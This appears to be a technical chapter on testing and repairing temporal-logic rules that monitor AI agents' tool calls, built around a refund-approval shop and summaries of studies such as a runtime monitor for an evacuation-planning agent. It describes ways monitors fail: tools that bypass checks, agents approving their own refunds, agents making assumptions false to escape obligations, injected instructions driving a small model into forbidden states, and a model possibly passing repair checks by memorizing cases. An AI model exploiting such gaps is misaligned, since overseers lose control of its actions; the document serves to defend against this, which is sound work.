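| Trace | Staff's label | Faulty formula it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨approve(5), refund(5)⟩ | acceptable | G(refund(o) → F approve(o)) |
| ⟨refund(5), approve(5)⟩ | unacceptable | G(refund(o) → F approve(o)) |
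| ⟨approve(5), read_order(5), refund(5)⟩ | acceptable | G(refund(o) → Y approve(o)) |
| ⟨approve(5), refund(6)⟩ | unacceptable | G(refund → O approve) |
| ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(5)⟩ | unacceptable | G(refund(o) → O approve(o)) |
| ⟨read_order(5), send_message⟩ | acceptable | ¬refund(o) U approve(o) |

The single-use approval rule, G(refund(o) → Y(¬refund(o) S approve(o))), agrees with all six labels.

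Engineers should write the labels before the formula, because otherwise they may copy the formula's verdicts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a similar mistake in their own software, which runs agents and checks whether they have finished their tasks. They meant to reserve less than half of each run's time limit for winding down, but for a 60-second limit the program reserved exactly 30 seconds. Their test passed because they had copied its expected value, 30 seconds, from the code.

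Labeled traces catch wrong operators, events out of sequence, and missing order numbers, but only in situations that someone thought to include. None of the six traces contains store credit, for example, so they can't reveal that the shop has no rule for it.

Hand-typed traces can also hide a wrong tool name. If the engineer writes `issue_refund` in both the formula and the traces, the formula's results match every label, but the deployed rule never blocks a refund because the tool's actual name is `refund`. The engineer can catch this error by running the real tools in a test environment and labeling the traces that the logging code produces.

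### A trace that separates two candidates

Two engineers, or two attempts by a language model, may produce different formulas for the same sentence. A program can search for a trace that satisfies the first formula but violates the second, and then for one that does the reverse. If neither search finds a trace, the formulas are equivalent and either can be used. If a search does find one, the engineer asks the staff whether that trace is acceptable.

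| Candidate formulas | A shortest separating trace | Question for the staff |
|---|---|---|
| G(refund → O approve) and G(refund → F approve) | ⟨refund, approve⟩ | May the approval come after the refund? |
| ¬refund W approve and ¬refund U approve | ⟨read_order⟩ | Must every session contain an approval? |
| G(refund(o) → O approve(o)) and the single-use rule | ⟨approve(5), refund(5), refund(5)⟩ | Does one approval cover two refunds? |

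This test finds any difference between the candidates, even one the engineer would not have thought to test. It misses errors that both candidates share, so candidates from different people or models are more useful. For example, if neither formula names the order, no separating trace will show that an approval of order 5 permits a refund on order 6.

Software testers use a similar search on models of programs. *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (2019) describes how a model checker can look for two runs, one from the original model and one from an altered copy, that have the same inputs but eventually produce different outputs. Those inputs become a test that can tell the two models apart.

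### Small changes to the formula

An engineer can check a test suite by altering the formula and seeing whether any labeled trace gets a different verdict. Testers call the altered formula a mutant. *FORMT* (2010), a draft paper on testing logical specifications, sets the goal that every mutant that differs in meaning from the original should be detected by at least one test case.

Suppose the engineer has written G(refund(o) → O approve(o)) and has only three labeled traces. The traces ⟨approve(5), refund(5)⟩ and ⟨read_order(5), send_message⟩ are labeled acceptable, and ⟨refund(5)⟩ is labeled unacceptable.

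| Change | Mutant | Do the three traces detect it? | Trace that would detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O becomes F | G(refund(o) → F approve(o)) | yes | already in the suite |
| → becomes ∧ | G(refund(o) ∧ O approve(o)) | yes | already in the suite |
| refund becomes store_credit | G(store_credit(o) → O approve(o)) | yes | already in the suite |
| O becomes Y | G(refund(o) → Y approve(o)) | no | ⟨approve(5), read_order(5), refund(5)⟩ |
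| G removed | refund(o) → O approve(o) | no | ⟨read_order(5), refund(5)⟩ |
| Order number removed from approve | G(refund(o) → O approve) | no | ⟨approve(5), refund(6)⟩ |
| Y added before O | G(refund(o) → Y O approve(o)) | no | none |

For each undetected mutant, the engineer can search for a trace that satisfies either the mutant or the original property but not both, and add it to the suite. No such trace exists for the last mutant, because only one event occurs per step in the shop, so an approval and a refund can't happen at the same step.

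Mutation can expose a fault in the original formula when staff label the new traces. Suppose the engineer had started with G(refund(o) → Y approve(o)). Changing Y to O produces a mutant that accepts ⟨approve(5), read_order(5), refund(5)⟩, which the original rejects. Staff label this trace acceptable, so the original is wrong to reject it.

However, a test suite can detect every mutant and still miss an error in the original formula. After the engineer adds the three traces from the table, the suite detects every mutant that differs from the original. The original agrees with all six labels, yet it lets one approval cover two refunds. Small changes to the formula are also unlikely to reveal a missing rule, such as a limit on the amount.

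Deleting a whole rule is a larger mutation. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests this on a policy that authorizes agents' tool calls. Its test suite has 12 scenarios with a single action and 8 with several, and three implementations of the policy each gave the right answer in all 20. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of actions from the hand-coded implementation, it still got all 12 single-action scenarios right but wrongly allowed 4 of the other 8. A suite with only single-action scenarios wouldn't have detected the missing rules.

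Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that each program implements the intended policy on these cases. They recommend adding mutation tests and scenarios written by other people.

### Variants of good runs as well as bad ones

The rule G ¬refund forbids all refunds, so it would pass any test suite made up only of runs in which the agent issues an unapproved refund. A suite also needs runs the rule should accept, varied enough to expose rules that are only slightly too strict.

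A program can generate these traces from a template such as ⟨verify_identity(17), read_order(5), approve(5), refund(5), send_message⟩. To make good variants, it can change the order number throughout or insert harmless calls between the approval and the refund. To make bad ones, it can move the approval after the refund or change only the approval's order number. Each bad variant then has a good counterpart that differs only in whether the refunded order was approved first.

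Generated variants are good at exposing rules that depend on accidental details. For example, G(refund(o) → Y approve(o)) fails when the program inserts a call between the approval and the refund. But the program can vary only the details its author thought to vary, and its labels repeat any misunderstanding the author has of the policy. If the author believes that one approval covers any number of refunds, the program will label a double refund as good.

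### The evacuation-agent study

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, used both hand-written and generated runs to test rules for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent chooses landing zones, requests clearance to launch and shares casualty records with other medical facilities. (Kekatos also led the replay study of recorded attacks in the previous section.)

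The rules cover where aircraft and records may go, which events must come first and how recently, and what free text such as a cargo description contains. For example, a launch requires a recent clearance and a recent launch authority, and an aircraft collecting an urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report. The monitor tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and allows the call only if the result obeys the rules.

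Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate runs for the evacuation agent, and nine of each for a second agent that plans supply convoys. A third suite, for an agent that handles civilian personal data, had five of each. In the evacuation suite, the monitor stopped all nine attacks and allowed all nine legitimate runs when it used every check and also blocked suspected violations. When it used only one kind of check, seven of the nine attacks succeeded.

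Nine attacks are too few to measure a low failure rate. Even with no misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 29.9%. The convoy suite gave identical results, but its runs have the same structure as the evacuation runs by design, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

They therefore generated 400 scenarios for each of the two planning agents, in seven families based on the hand-written runs. The generator varied distances, the timing of authorities, the delay before launch and the cargo, and it inserted harmless calls at random points. A legitimate scenario differed from an attack only in the parameter that decided whether the run broke a rule.

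### The defects and their fixes

The generator immediately exposed a rule that was too strict. The rule requires someone to authorize the release of records before the agent opens a channel for sharing them. The monitor looked up this authorization by the destination's security domain in one part of the program and by the partner's name in another. It therefore missed existing authorizations and refused all 33 legitimate runs in which someone had authorized the release first.

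The hand-written attack on this rule contained no authority, so the lookup would have failed under either key, and the monitor gave the right verdict despite the defect. Evidently, none of the nine hand-written legitimate runs granted an authority and then opened a channel. Kekatos and colleagues fixed the defect by using the destination as the key in both places. The corrected monitor missed no generated attacks (95% confidence interval up to 1.8%) and refused no legitimate scenarios (up to 2.0%).

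The same mistake in the shop would be to store approvals by order number and look them up by customer number. A test on the trace ⟨refund(5)⟩ would pass because the rule correctly rejects a refund with no approval. The engineer would notice the defect only by testing ⟨approve(5), refund(5)⟩, which the rule would wrongly reject.

Another defect was that three of the five tools that could put a casualty record in a new location didn't go through the check on where records may be. Kekatos and colleagues had found these three separately and by accident, so they added a systematic test. It tries to place a record in a forbidden location with every tool that can place one, and requires a refusal. All five tools now pass. In the shop, a similar test would try to compensate a customer without an approval, using every tool that can do so, and require a refusal. This would find the missing rule for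 store credit, provided that store_credit is on the list of tools to try.

The rules also accepted approvals from the agent itself, because they required authority without specifying who had to grant it. The event format already recorded who performed each action, but the rules didn't use that record. After the fix, only an event from someone other than the agent can satisfy a requirement for authority. An engineer at the shop could test this with a run in which the agent approves its own refund, which staff would label unacceptable.

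Two conditions in the launch rule, one flagging a launch without clearance and the other a launch without launch authority, never fired in the hand-written suites. Kekatos and colleagues consider this correct, because no attack in either suite omits a clearance. But it also means that those suites provide no evidence that the conditions work. Mutation testing would have revealed this, because deleting both conditions changes no verdict in those suites. Adding one launch without a clearance and one without launch authority would test both. The generated scenarios vary the timing of both events and may exercise the conditions, but the paper doesn't report their results for each condition.

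### Why agreement between monitors isn't enough

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own monitor for the temporal rules and compared it with MonPoly, an existing program that checks temporal rules with time limits. The 18 evacuation runs contain 32 time points, and both monitors reported violations at the same six.

A third program, DejaVu, flagged five of the six violations. The sixth was a missed one-hour deadline, which the version of DejaVu's logic used in the comparison can't express. The comparison also exposed an error in how the export placed events in the log, which was corrected before the reported experiments.

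Such agreement is evidence that the monitor evaluates its formulas correctly, but not that the formulas are right, because the programs received the same rules and the same record of events. If the shop gave G(refund → F approve) to two monitors, both would accept ⟨refund, approve⟩, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Kekatos and colleagues report that correcting the faulty authority lookup didn't change the agreement with MonPoly, so the monitors had apparently agreed even while the lookup was refusing legitimate runs. The comparison covers only the temporal rules, and the checks on locations and text ran only on the researchers' own code.

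### Tests with a working agent

Kekatos and colleagues also connected the monitor to a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and ran 12 episodes in each of four conditions. When they planted a malicious instruction, the agent reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. Without the planted instruction, it reached a forbidden state in 1 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there was no planted instruction and 2.4 when there was one, so it could considerably disrupt ordinary work.

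In a larger test, a simple program that didn't know the rules replaced the language model for 400 episodes. Without the monitor, it broke the rules in 77% of episodes. With the monitor, it never broke them, but it delivered the casualty's record in only 85% of episodes, down from 100%. In all 60 failures, the agent couldn't reach any facility allowed to have the record. The monitor refused a call in 308 episodes, also 77%, so it seems to have intervened only in episodes that would otherwise have broken a rule.

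The researchers acknowledge that a test suite designed against a specification will make the specification look better than it is. They wrote both the attacks and the rules, and the generated scenarios stay within the same seven families. They didn't test the system on runs collected by anyone else. The text check only matches words on a fixed list, and the time and distance limits are adjustable settings, not validated military doctrine. They found the unchecked tools and the self-issued approvals after finishing the rest of the evaluation, then reran all the experiments. They don't claim that their search for such defects was exhaustive.

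### Assertions as regression tests

A correct rule can become wrong when the agent or its tools change. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (Sheffler, 2025) uses temporal assertions as regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken. Its example is a Google tutorial system in which a weather agent passes greetings and farewells to two other agents.

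| If this happens | This must follow immediately |
|---|---|
| Transfer to the greeting agent | Say hello, then transfer back to the weather agent |
| Transfer to the farewell agent | Say goodbye, then transfer back to the weather agent |
| Transfer to the weather agent | Look up the weather, or transfer to one of the other agents |

Because the assertions check tool calls rather than wording, they still work when a new model phrases its replies differently. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet running all three agents, ten runs produced no failures. When the much smaller Llama 3.2 ran the greeting and farewell agents, the assertions flagged 3 of 10 runs. In the example Sheffler prints, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself instead of to the weather agent.

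These were real errors, but ten runs per setup are too few to estimate each setup's failure rate. The test script contains prompts for a greeting and the weather but no goodbye, so the farewell assertion probably passed all 20 runs without being triggered.

A regression test may also fail because the rule is wrong. If a new model looked up the user's name before greeting them, the first assertion would fail because it requires the greeting to come next. The developer would have to decide whether to change the agent or relax the assertion. Sheffler notes that the method can't detect errors in the meaning of text, and that developers have to define the events and write the assertions by hand.

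The shop could rerun its labeled traces whenever someone changes the refund formula, the log format or a tool's name. When it changes the language model, it also needs new runs from the agent.

### When a test suite stops finding errors

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often hand-written completion checks accept defective work. These checks are ordinary programs, not temporal formulas, and they test whether an agent has finished a task such as reconciling accounts or writing a contract clause. The researchers automatically damaged finished work that a check had accepted. The type of damage determined whether the result counted as defective, so the label didn't depend on whether the check accepted the damaged work.

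The researchers' tests exposed 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. One check for balanced accounts accepted an empty ledger because its debits and credits were both zero. After the researchers repaired the checks, the same tests found no more defects. The checks rejected all 171 pieces of defective work and accepted all 62 pieces with harmless edits.

The researchers then froze the checks and tested them on a different kind of damage. The first tests had emptied whole files or filled them with meaningless text. The new ones kept the structure but removed the content, for example by leaving documents with headings but no text. The frozen checks accepted 14 of 60 defective pieces (23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.4% to 35.4%) and rejected none of 35 harmless edits.

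The count was originally 21 of 67, but the researchers removed seven pieces after finding on review that they weren't defective. For one of them, the task was to remove fixed waiting times from a set of software tests. The damage had deleted the contents of the tests, including any waiting times, so the result met the requirement.

The 23.3% measures particular checks against one kind of damage, and it shouldn't be used as an error rate for agent rules. The researchers, who describe themselves as independent, wrote the checks, selected the tasks and designed the damage, but they have released their code and test cases so others can repeat the measurement. The contrast between 0 of 171 and 14 of 60 is more informative than either number, because it shows that a perfect score means little once engineers have repaired a check against the same tests.

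Tests from outside authors can expose faulty checks. In another experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues had five AI coding agents write defective work after seeing the purpose of each task but not the check. The 38 resulting test cases exposed 16 defects in the checks. Four were in a check that every program module has a test. The automatic damage couldn't assess that check because it changed only one file at a time.

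Once a test suite stops finding errors in the shop's refund rule, the engineer should change the kind of variant. If the rule handles every reordering of approvals and refunds correctly, the engineer will probably learn more by varying who gave the approval or how much the agent paid than by generating another thousand reorderings.

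## How is a faulty property repaired?

Once a test exposes a fault, the engineer has to change the rule without introducing another fault. If the rule accepts runs the shop would reject, the engineer strengthens it so that it accepts fewer. If it rejects runs the shop would accept, the engineer weakens it. If a proposition stands for the wrong event, the formula may be fine, in which case the engineer only has to correct the mapping from propositions to events.

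| Fault | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool has a different name | Correct the event mapping | G(issue_refund → O approve) | G(refund → O approve) |
| One approval covers two refunds | Strengthen | G(refund(o) → O approve(o)) | G(refund(o) → Y(¬refund(o) S approve(o))) |
| Sessions with no approval fail | Weaken | ¬refund U approve | ¬refund W approve |
| A refund on one order blocks refunds on others | Narrow the scope | G(refund → ¬Y O refund) | G(refund(o) → ¬Y O refund(o)) |
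| The ban ignores reviews that nobody closes | Widen the scope | G((open_review ∧ F close_review) → (¬refund U close_review)) | G(open_review → (¬refund W close_review)) |
| The agent owes a refund that staff may never approve | Add an assumption | G(complaint → F refund) | G(complaint → F approve) → G(complaint → F refund) |

Some rules need two repairs. In G(refund → Y approve), changing Y to O allows other events between the approval and the refund, and adding the order number stops an approval of one order from covering a refund on another.

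### Rules that conflict

The last row of the table concerns a fault that involves two rules. Suppose the shop promises that every complaint is eventually refunded, and keeps its approval rule:

G(complaint → F refund)

G(refund → O approve)

Both rules can hold together, as they do on ⟨complaint, approve, refund⟩. But the agent can't guarantee both, because staff control approvals. If a customer complains and nobody ever approves a refund, paying breaks the approval rule and not paying breaks the promise. The pair is therefore satisfiable but not realizable, even if the agent gets a turn after every event.

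*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives an example with the same structure. An arbiter, a program that shares a resource between two processes, must eventually grant every request but must not grant any while the resource is locked. The environment can force any arbiter to break one of these requirements by making one request and keeping the resource locked forever. Such a plan is called a counterstrategy. In the shop, the counterstrategy is to complain once and never approve.

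The engineer could remove the shop's conflict in at least three ways:

| Repair | New specification | What happens if nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Allow escalation | G(complaint → F(refund ∨ escalate)) and the approval rule | The agent passes the complaint to a manager |
| Assume that approval comes | G(complaint → F approve) → G(complaint → F refund), and the approval rule | The agent waits, and the customer gets nothing |
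| Drop the approval rule | G(complaint → F refund) | The agent pays without approval |

All three specifications are realizable, so a realizability checker accepts them all. The only reason to reject the third is that the shop intends to control refunds. The escalation rule also needs review, because an agent that escalated every complaint and never paid anyone would satisfy it.

*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) lists two possible repairs for the arbiter. One assumes that the resource is unlocked again and again. The other replaces the rule about locks with a rule that the two processes never have access at the same time. This second repair, which is similar to dropping the approval rule, is realizable but lets the arbiter grant access to a locked resource. Brizzio and colleagues write that a domain expert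 would have to decide which repair is acceptable.

### When the assumption is false

An engineer who adds an assumption also has to decide which rules depend on it. Suppose the engineer puts both of the shop's rules after the arrow:

G(complaint → F approve) → (G(complaint → F refund) ∧ G(refund → O approve))

In the finished run ⟨complaint, refund⟩, nobody approved anything. The assumption is false, so the whole formula is true, and a program checking the log would accept an unapproved refund. The version in the table avoids this by keeping the approval rule outside the implication. If staff never approve a refund, the agent doesn't have to pay one and still isn't allowed to.

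An agent built to satisfy the faulty formula would probably not pay early, because an approval could still arrive and make the assumption true. But if the assumption includes a deadline, such as approval within three steps of a complaint, missing the deadline makes the assumption permanently false, and the formula then permits the agent to do anything. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, describe this as a basic limitation of specifications that consist of assumptions and guarantees.

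An agent may itself be able to make the assumption false. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022), in *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, note that the system then wins under the standard definition of realizability. Suppose the shop's staff see only the complaints that the agent forwards. If the agent forwards none, it gets no approvals, so the assumption fails and the agent owes no refunds. Assuming G(forward → F approve) instead prevents this, because the assumption stays true when the agent forwards nothing, and the agent still owes the refund.

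### Finding the rules that conflict

When a specification has dozens of rules, the engineer first has to find the ones that conflict. An unrealizable core is a set of rules that the agent can't guarantee together, but could guarantee if the engineer removed any one of them. A program can find a core by removing one rule at a time and checking the rest. If the remaining rules still conflict, the program leaves that rule out. Otherwise it puts the rule back. This works because adding a rule for the agent can never resolve a conflict.

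Take the shop's three original rules plus the promise to refund complaints, and leave out order numbers:

| Rule removed | Rules remaining | Can the agent guarantee them? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify first | Approve first, refund once, refund complaints | no | leave it out |
| Approve first | Refund once, refund complaints | no | leave it out |
| Refund once | Refund complaints | yes | put it back |
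| Refund complaints | Refund once | yes | put it back |

The core is "refund once" and "refund complaints". A customer who complains again after a refund must get a second one, which "refund once" forbids. If the program had tried removing "refund once" before "approve first", it would have found the other core, "approve first" and "refund complaints".

A repair has to change at least one rule in every core. Assuming that approval comes, or dropping the approval rule, resolves only the conflict over approvals. Allowing escalation resolves both conflicts because it changes the promise about complaints, the only rule the two cores share.

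*Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) presents a faster way to find one core and an algorithm, Punch, that finds all of them. Punch finds a first core, then deletes each of its rules in turn from the full set and searches the remaining rules for more cores. It can also find the rules common to all cores without listing every core, so the engineer can see whether changing a single rule could be enough to repair the specification.

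Maoz and Shalom tested their algorithms on specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL for which realizability takes much less computation to check. Of 40 unrealizable specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots, 28 had more than one core and 5 had at least 50. A typical core contained about 5 of 25 rules. They didn't test whether engineers find cores helpful, and students with no experience of LTL may make different mistakes from professionals.

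### AuRUS

Brizzio and colleagues built AuRUS, a program that searches for repairs automatically. Earlier tools mostly added assumptions, but AuRUS can change both the assumptions and the agent's rules, and it accepts any LTL specification.

AuRUS uses a genetic algorithm, which varies a population of candidate specifications and keeps the best. It starts by adding simple assumptions to the original specification, such as that a certain input occurs infinitely often. These starting assumptions mention only inputs, since the system could falsify an assumption about its own outputs. AuRUS then creates new candidates by crossover, which moves part of a formula from one candidate into another, and by mutation, which changes an operator or a proposition. For the arbiter, two mutations turn the rule about locks into the rule against simultaneous access.

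AuRUS scores each candidate S′ against the original specification S:

f(S′) = α · status(S′) + β · synSim(S, S′) + γ · semSim(S, S′)

The status is 1 if the candidate is satisfiable and realizable, 0.5 if it is satisfiable but unrealizable, and lower if it contains a contradiction. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term.

Syntactic similarity, synSim, compares the text of the specifications. AuRUS counts the subformulas that S and S′ share, divides that number by the total in S and by the total in S′, and averages the two fractions. Semantic similarity, semSim, does the same with behaviours:

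semSim(S, S′) = ½ · (#(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S ∧ S′, k) / #(S′, k))

Here #(S, k) is the number of behaviours up to length k that satisfy S. This second measure is needed because a small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a rule's meaning.

The two measures can give different results for the shop. Suppose the original specification is the conjunction of G(complaint → F refund) and ¬refund W approve, the approval rule written with future operators. The table compares two repairs, counting finished runs of three events drawn from complaint, approve, refund and escalate.

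| | Allow escalation | Replace the approval rule with "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Subformulas in the original, the repair and both | 8, 10, 5 | 8, 6, 5 |
| Syntactic similarity | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Runs accepted by the original, the repair and both | 16, 22, 16 | 16, 36, 16 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Score with α = 0.7, β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 | 0.929 | 0.917 |
| Score with α = 0.9, β = 0.05, γ = 0.05 | 0.971 | 0.973 |

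Deleting the approval rule admits more new behaviour than the escalation repair, although it looks like the smaller edit. Brizzio and colleagues list both sets of weights among those that typically perform well, but the first ranks escalation above deletion and the second reverses the order. AuRUS counts longer, unending behaviours, so its scores would differ from these. Neither measure accounts for the shop caring more about unapproved refunds than about escalations.

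Counting behaviours exactly is slow, so AuRUS estimates the number. It turns the formula into an automaton and records in a matrix how many transitions lead from each state to each other state. Raising the matrix to the power k gives the number of paths of length k. For G(p → X q), the automaton has one state in which nothing is due and another in which q is due. The matrix is

[2 2; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. From the first state, two of the four combinations of p and q lead back to it and two lead to the second state. From the second state q must be true, which leaves one transition to each state. For k = 4, the estimate is 108. The exact method, which counts behaviours that end in a repeating loop, gives 351. AuRUS needs only the relative sizes, and on ten sets of 50 formulas the estimate reproduced the exact ranking in nine sets and misplaced two formulas in the other.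 Each set took about 2 seconds, compared with about 6,000 for the exact count.

Brizzio and colleagues tested AuRUS on 26 unrealizable specifications: 5 from the literature, 13 from a competition for synthesis tools and 8 written by students. They ran it ten times on each, stopping after 1,000 candidates or two hours. Every run produced at least one realizable repair. AuRUS found an average of 467 repairs for the arbiter, which has only three rules, and 3 for each of two of the robot specifications. On average, it found 23 times as many repairs as random changes did, although random changes did better on three specifications.

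AuRUS also reproduced some of the repairs people had proposed for four of the specifications from the literature. This is the best evidence that its results can match what engineers want. The 100% success rate is weaker evidence because it counts any satisfiable and realizable result as a repair. Somebody still has to choose among the 467 repairs for the arbiter, and the evaluation doesn't test whether the ranking helps them choose well.

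### Changing what the agent can do

Sometimes the rule is right but the agent lacks the means to follow it. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer, et al., 2022) lets engineers either change the specification or extend the system. It represents a robot's mission as a contract, made up of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the robot. A library holds components that already implement certain contracts. In the paper's example, a robot patrols a store and greets customers.

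If the library can't fulfill the mission, the tool first selects the components that come closest. It can then keep the mission unchanged and use an operation called the quotient to compute the least demanding contract for a missing component that would complete the mission when combined with the selected ones. Alternatively, it can use two other operations, separation and merging, to patch the mission until the library can fulfill it.

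Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval, but its approval component records only that a staff member approved. Keeping the rule would lead to a contract for a component that checks for a manager's approval, while patching the rule might let any staff member approve. Mallozzi and colleagues state that their repairs remove as few behaviours as possible from the original specification. Such a repair depends on what is in the library, so the owner should still decide whether to change the component or the rule.

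Pacheck and Kress-Gazit leave the task unchanged and modify the robot's skills. Each skill has states in which it can start, states it passes through and states in which it ends. The intermediate states matter because a robot that mustn't carry drinks over electronics could start and finish in safe positions but pass over a laptop on the way. Their program suggests a change to a skill and tries to turn the changed skill into a physical movement. If the movement is impossible, the program adds that as a constraint and searches again. They demonstrated the method on two real robots.

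For the shop, a new tool resolves the conflict only if its effect doesn't depend on someone who may not respond. A request_approval tool isn't enough, because staff can ignore the request. A tool that automatically approves or escalates every complaint would work, but the owner would have to decide whether automatic approval counts as approval.

### Repairs by language models

Language models can propose repairs faster than an exhaustive search, and most recent systems have a formal tool check the proposals. In *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes new skills for a robot whose assumptions have failed. In one case, the assumption is that a cup can change between full and empty only on a table, but the cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it into an area where empty cups aren't allowed. The repair is a skill that takes the robot back.

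A program checks the syntax of the proposed skill, then checks whether the specification, updated with the skill and the violation, is realizable. If the specification is unrealizable, the model receives a description of the counterstrategy and tries again. Meng and colleagues demonstrated this on 12 violations. Because the model may change only the skills, it can't pass the check by deleting a rule from the task.

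Other systems let the model edit the specification itself. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) checks whether every run that a generated formula allows also obeys a separate set of safety constraints. If a run doesn't, that run guides the correction. The result is correct relative to those constraints, so an error in them would go unnoticed. A formula that allowed no runs would also pass this check, because the constraints only limit what a formula may allow.

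*ModelWisdom* (2026) repairs models written in TLA+, a language that describes systems as states and steps. A language model receives the checker's error messages and edits the TLA+ model until no errors remain or it reaches a limit. In a single-round mode, the user reviews each suggested fix before accepting it. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) addresses only syntax errors.

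Concrete counterexamples seem to help models considerably. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), models answered questions about what a machine must do, and the SMT solver Z3 checked the answers against a formal model of the requirements.

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
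| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The models were repairing answers, with the formal model held fixed. When a model repairs the formula, there is nothing equally reliable to check it against. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that once a solver runs a specification without error, the solver's output no longer reveals differences between the specification and what its author meant.

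### Repairs that fit the counterexample and lose the intent

The main objection to counterexample-guided repair is that it can eliminate the reported failure without correcting the underlying fault. Suppose a test shows that G(refund → O approve) accepts ⟨approve(5), refund(6)⟩. A language model might add G(refund(6) → O approve(6)). The revised specification rejects the reported run, as it should, but still accepts ⟨approve(5), refund(7)⟩.

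*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which several Claude models repaired specifications after seeing 28 short excerpts of recorded behaviour. The larger models could use this feedback, but the smallest, Haiku, could not. The experiment first rechecked the repairs on those same 28 excerpts. The paper acknowledges that a model could therefore have passed by recognizing each starting state and returning the expected result, so it also reports a replication that audits whether the repairs generalize.

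Repair searches that don't use a language model can also lose the intent of the original specification. Georgescu and colleagues discuss a version of the arbiter whose specification assumes that the resource is never locked, and so has to be changed to allow for a lock when one occurs. An earlier repair method weakened both that assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock to "true", which left a specification with no conditions on locks.

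Georgescu and colleagues therefore rank repairs, preferring the one with stronger guarantees when two have equivalent assumptions. Their algorithm first tries to weaken the violated assumption, and changes the guarantees only if no weaker assumption works. In that case, it uses runs from a counterstrategy to decide which guarantees to weaken. For the arbiter, assuming that the resource always becomes available again eventually is enough. Georgescu and colleagues report keeping all the original guarantees in their five case studies.

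Keeping every guarantee isn't always enough, however. Another repair they mention assumes that whenever the arbiter grants access, the resource is unlocked. This is logically equivalent to the rule that the arbiter must not grant access during a lock, so the repair turns the arbiter's duty into an assumption. Suppose the specification is a plain implication and the resource stays locked forever. If the arbiter grants nothing, the assumption holds but requests go unanswered, which violates the specification. The arbiter can satisfy the specification only by granting access to the locked resource, which makes the assumption false. The equivalent in the shop would be to assume that every refund has been approved.

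After any repair, the engineer should rerun the original counterexample, all the labeled example traces, and some traces that the person or program making the repair hasn't seen. Staff should also judge any traces that separate the old rule from the new one. The other checks depend on the repair:

| Repair | What may go wrong | Checks to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the event mapping | A rule that never triggered may now block good runs or conflict with other rules | Tool names, vacuity, good runs, realizability |
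| Strengthen a rule or widen a ban | The rule may block good runs, conflict with other rules or make them redundant | Good runs, realizability, vacuity of the whole set |
| Weaken a rule or narrow a ban | The rule may accept bad runs or stop having any effect | Bad runs, coverage, vacuity |
| Add an assumption | The assumption may be false in practice, or the agent may be able to make it false | Recorded runs, satisfiability of the assumptions, runs in which the assumption fails |
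| Add or change a tool | The tool may bypass an existing rule | Event mapping, coverage, realizability |

An assumption also needs monitoring after deployment. A monitor can't refute G(complaint → F approve) during a session, so the shop should add a deadline. If staff have 24 hours to approve, the monitor can report a missed deadline, and the agent can escalate the complaint while the approval rule stays in force.
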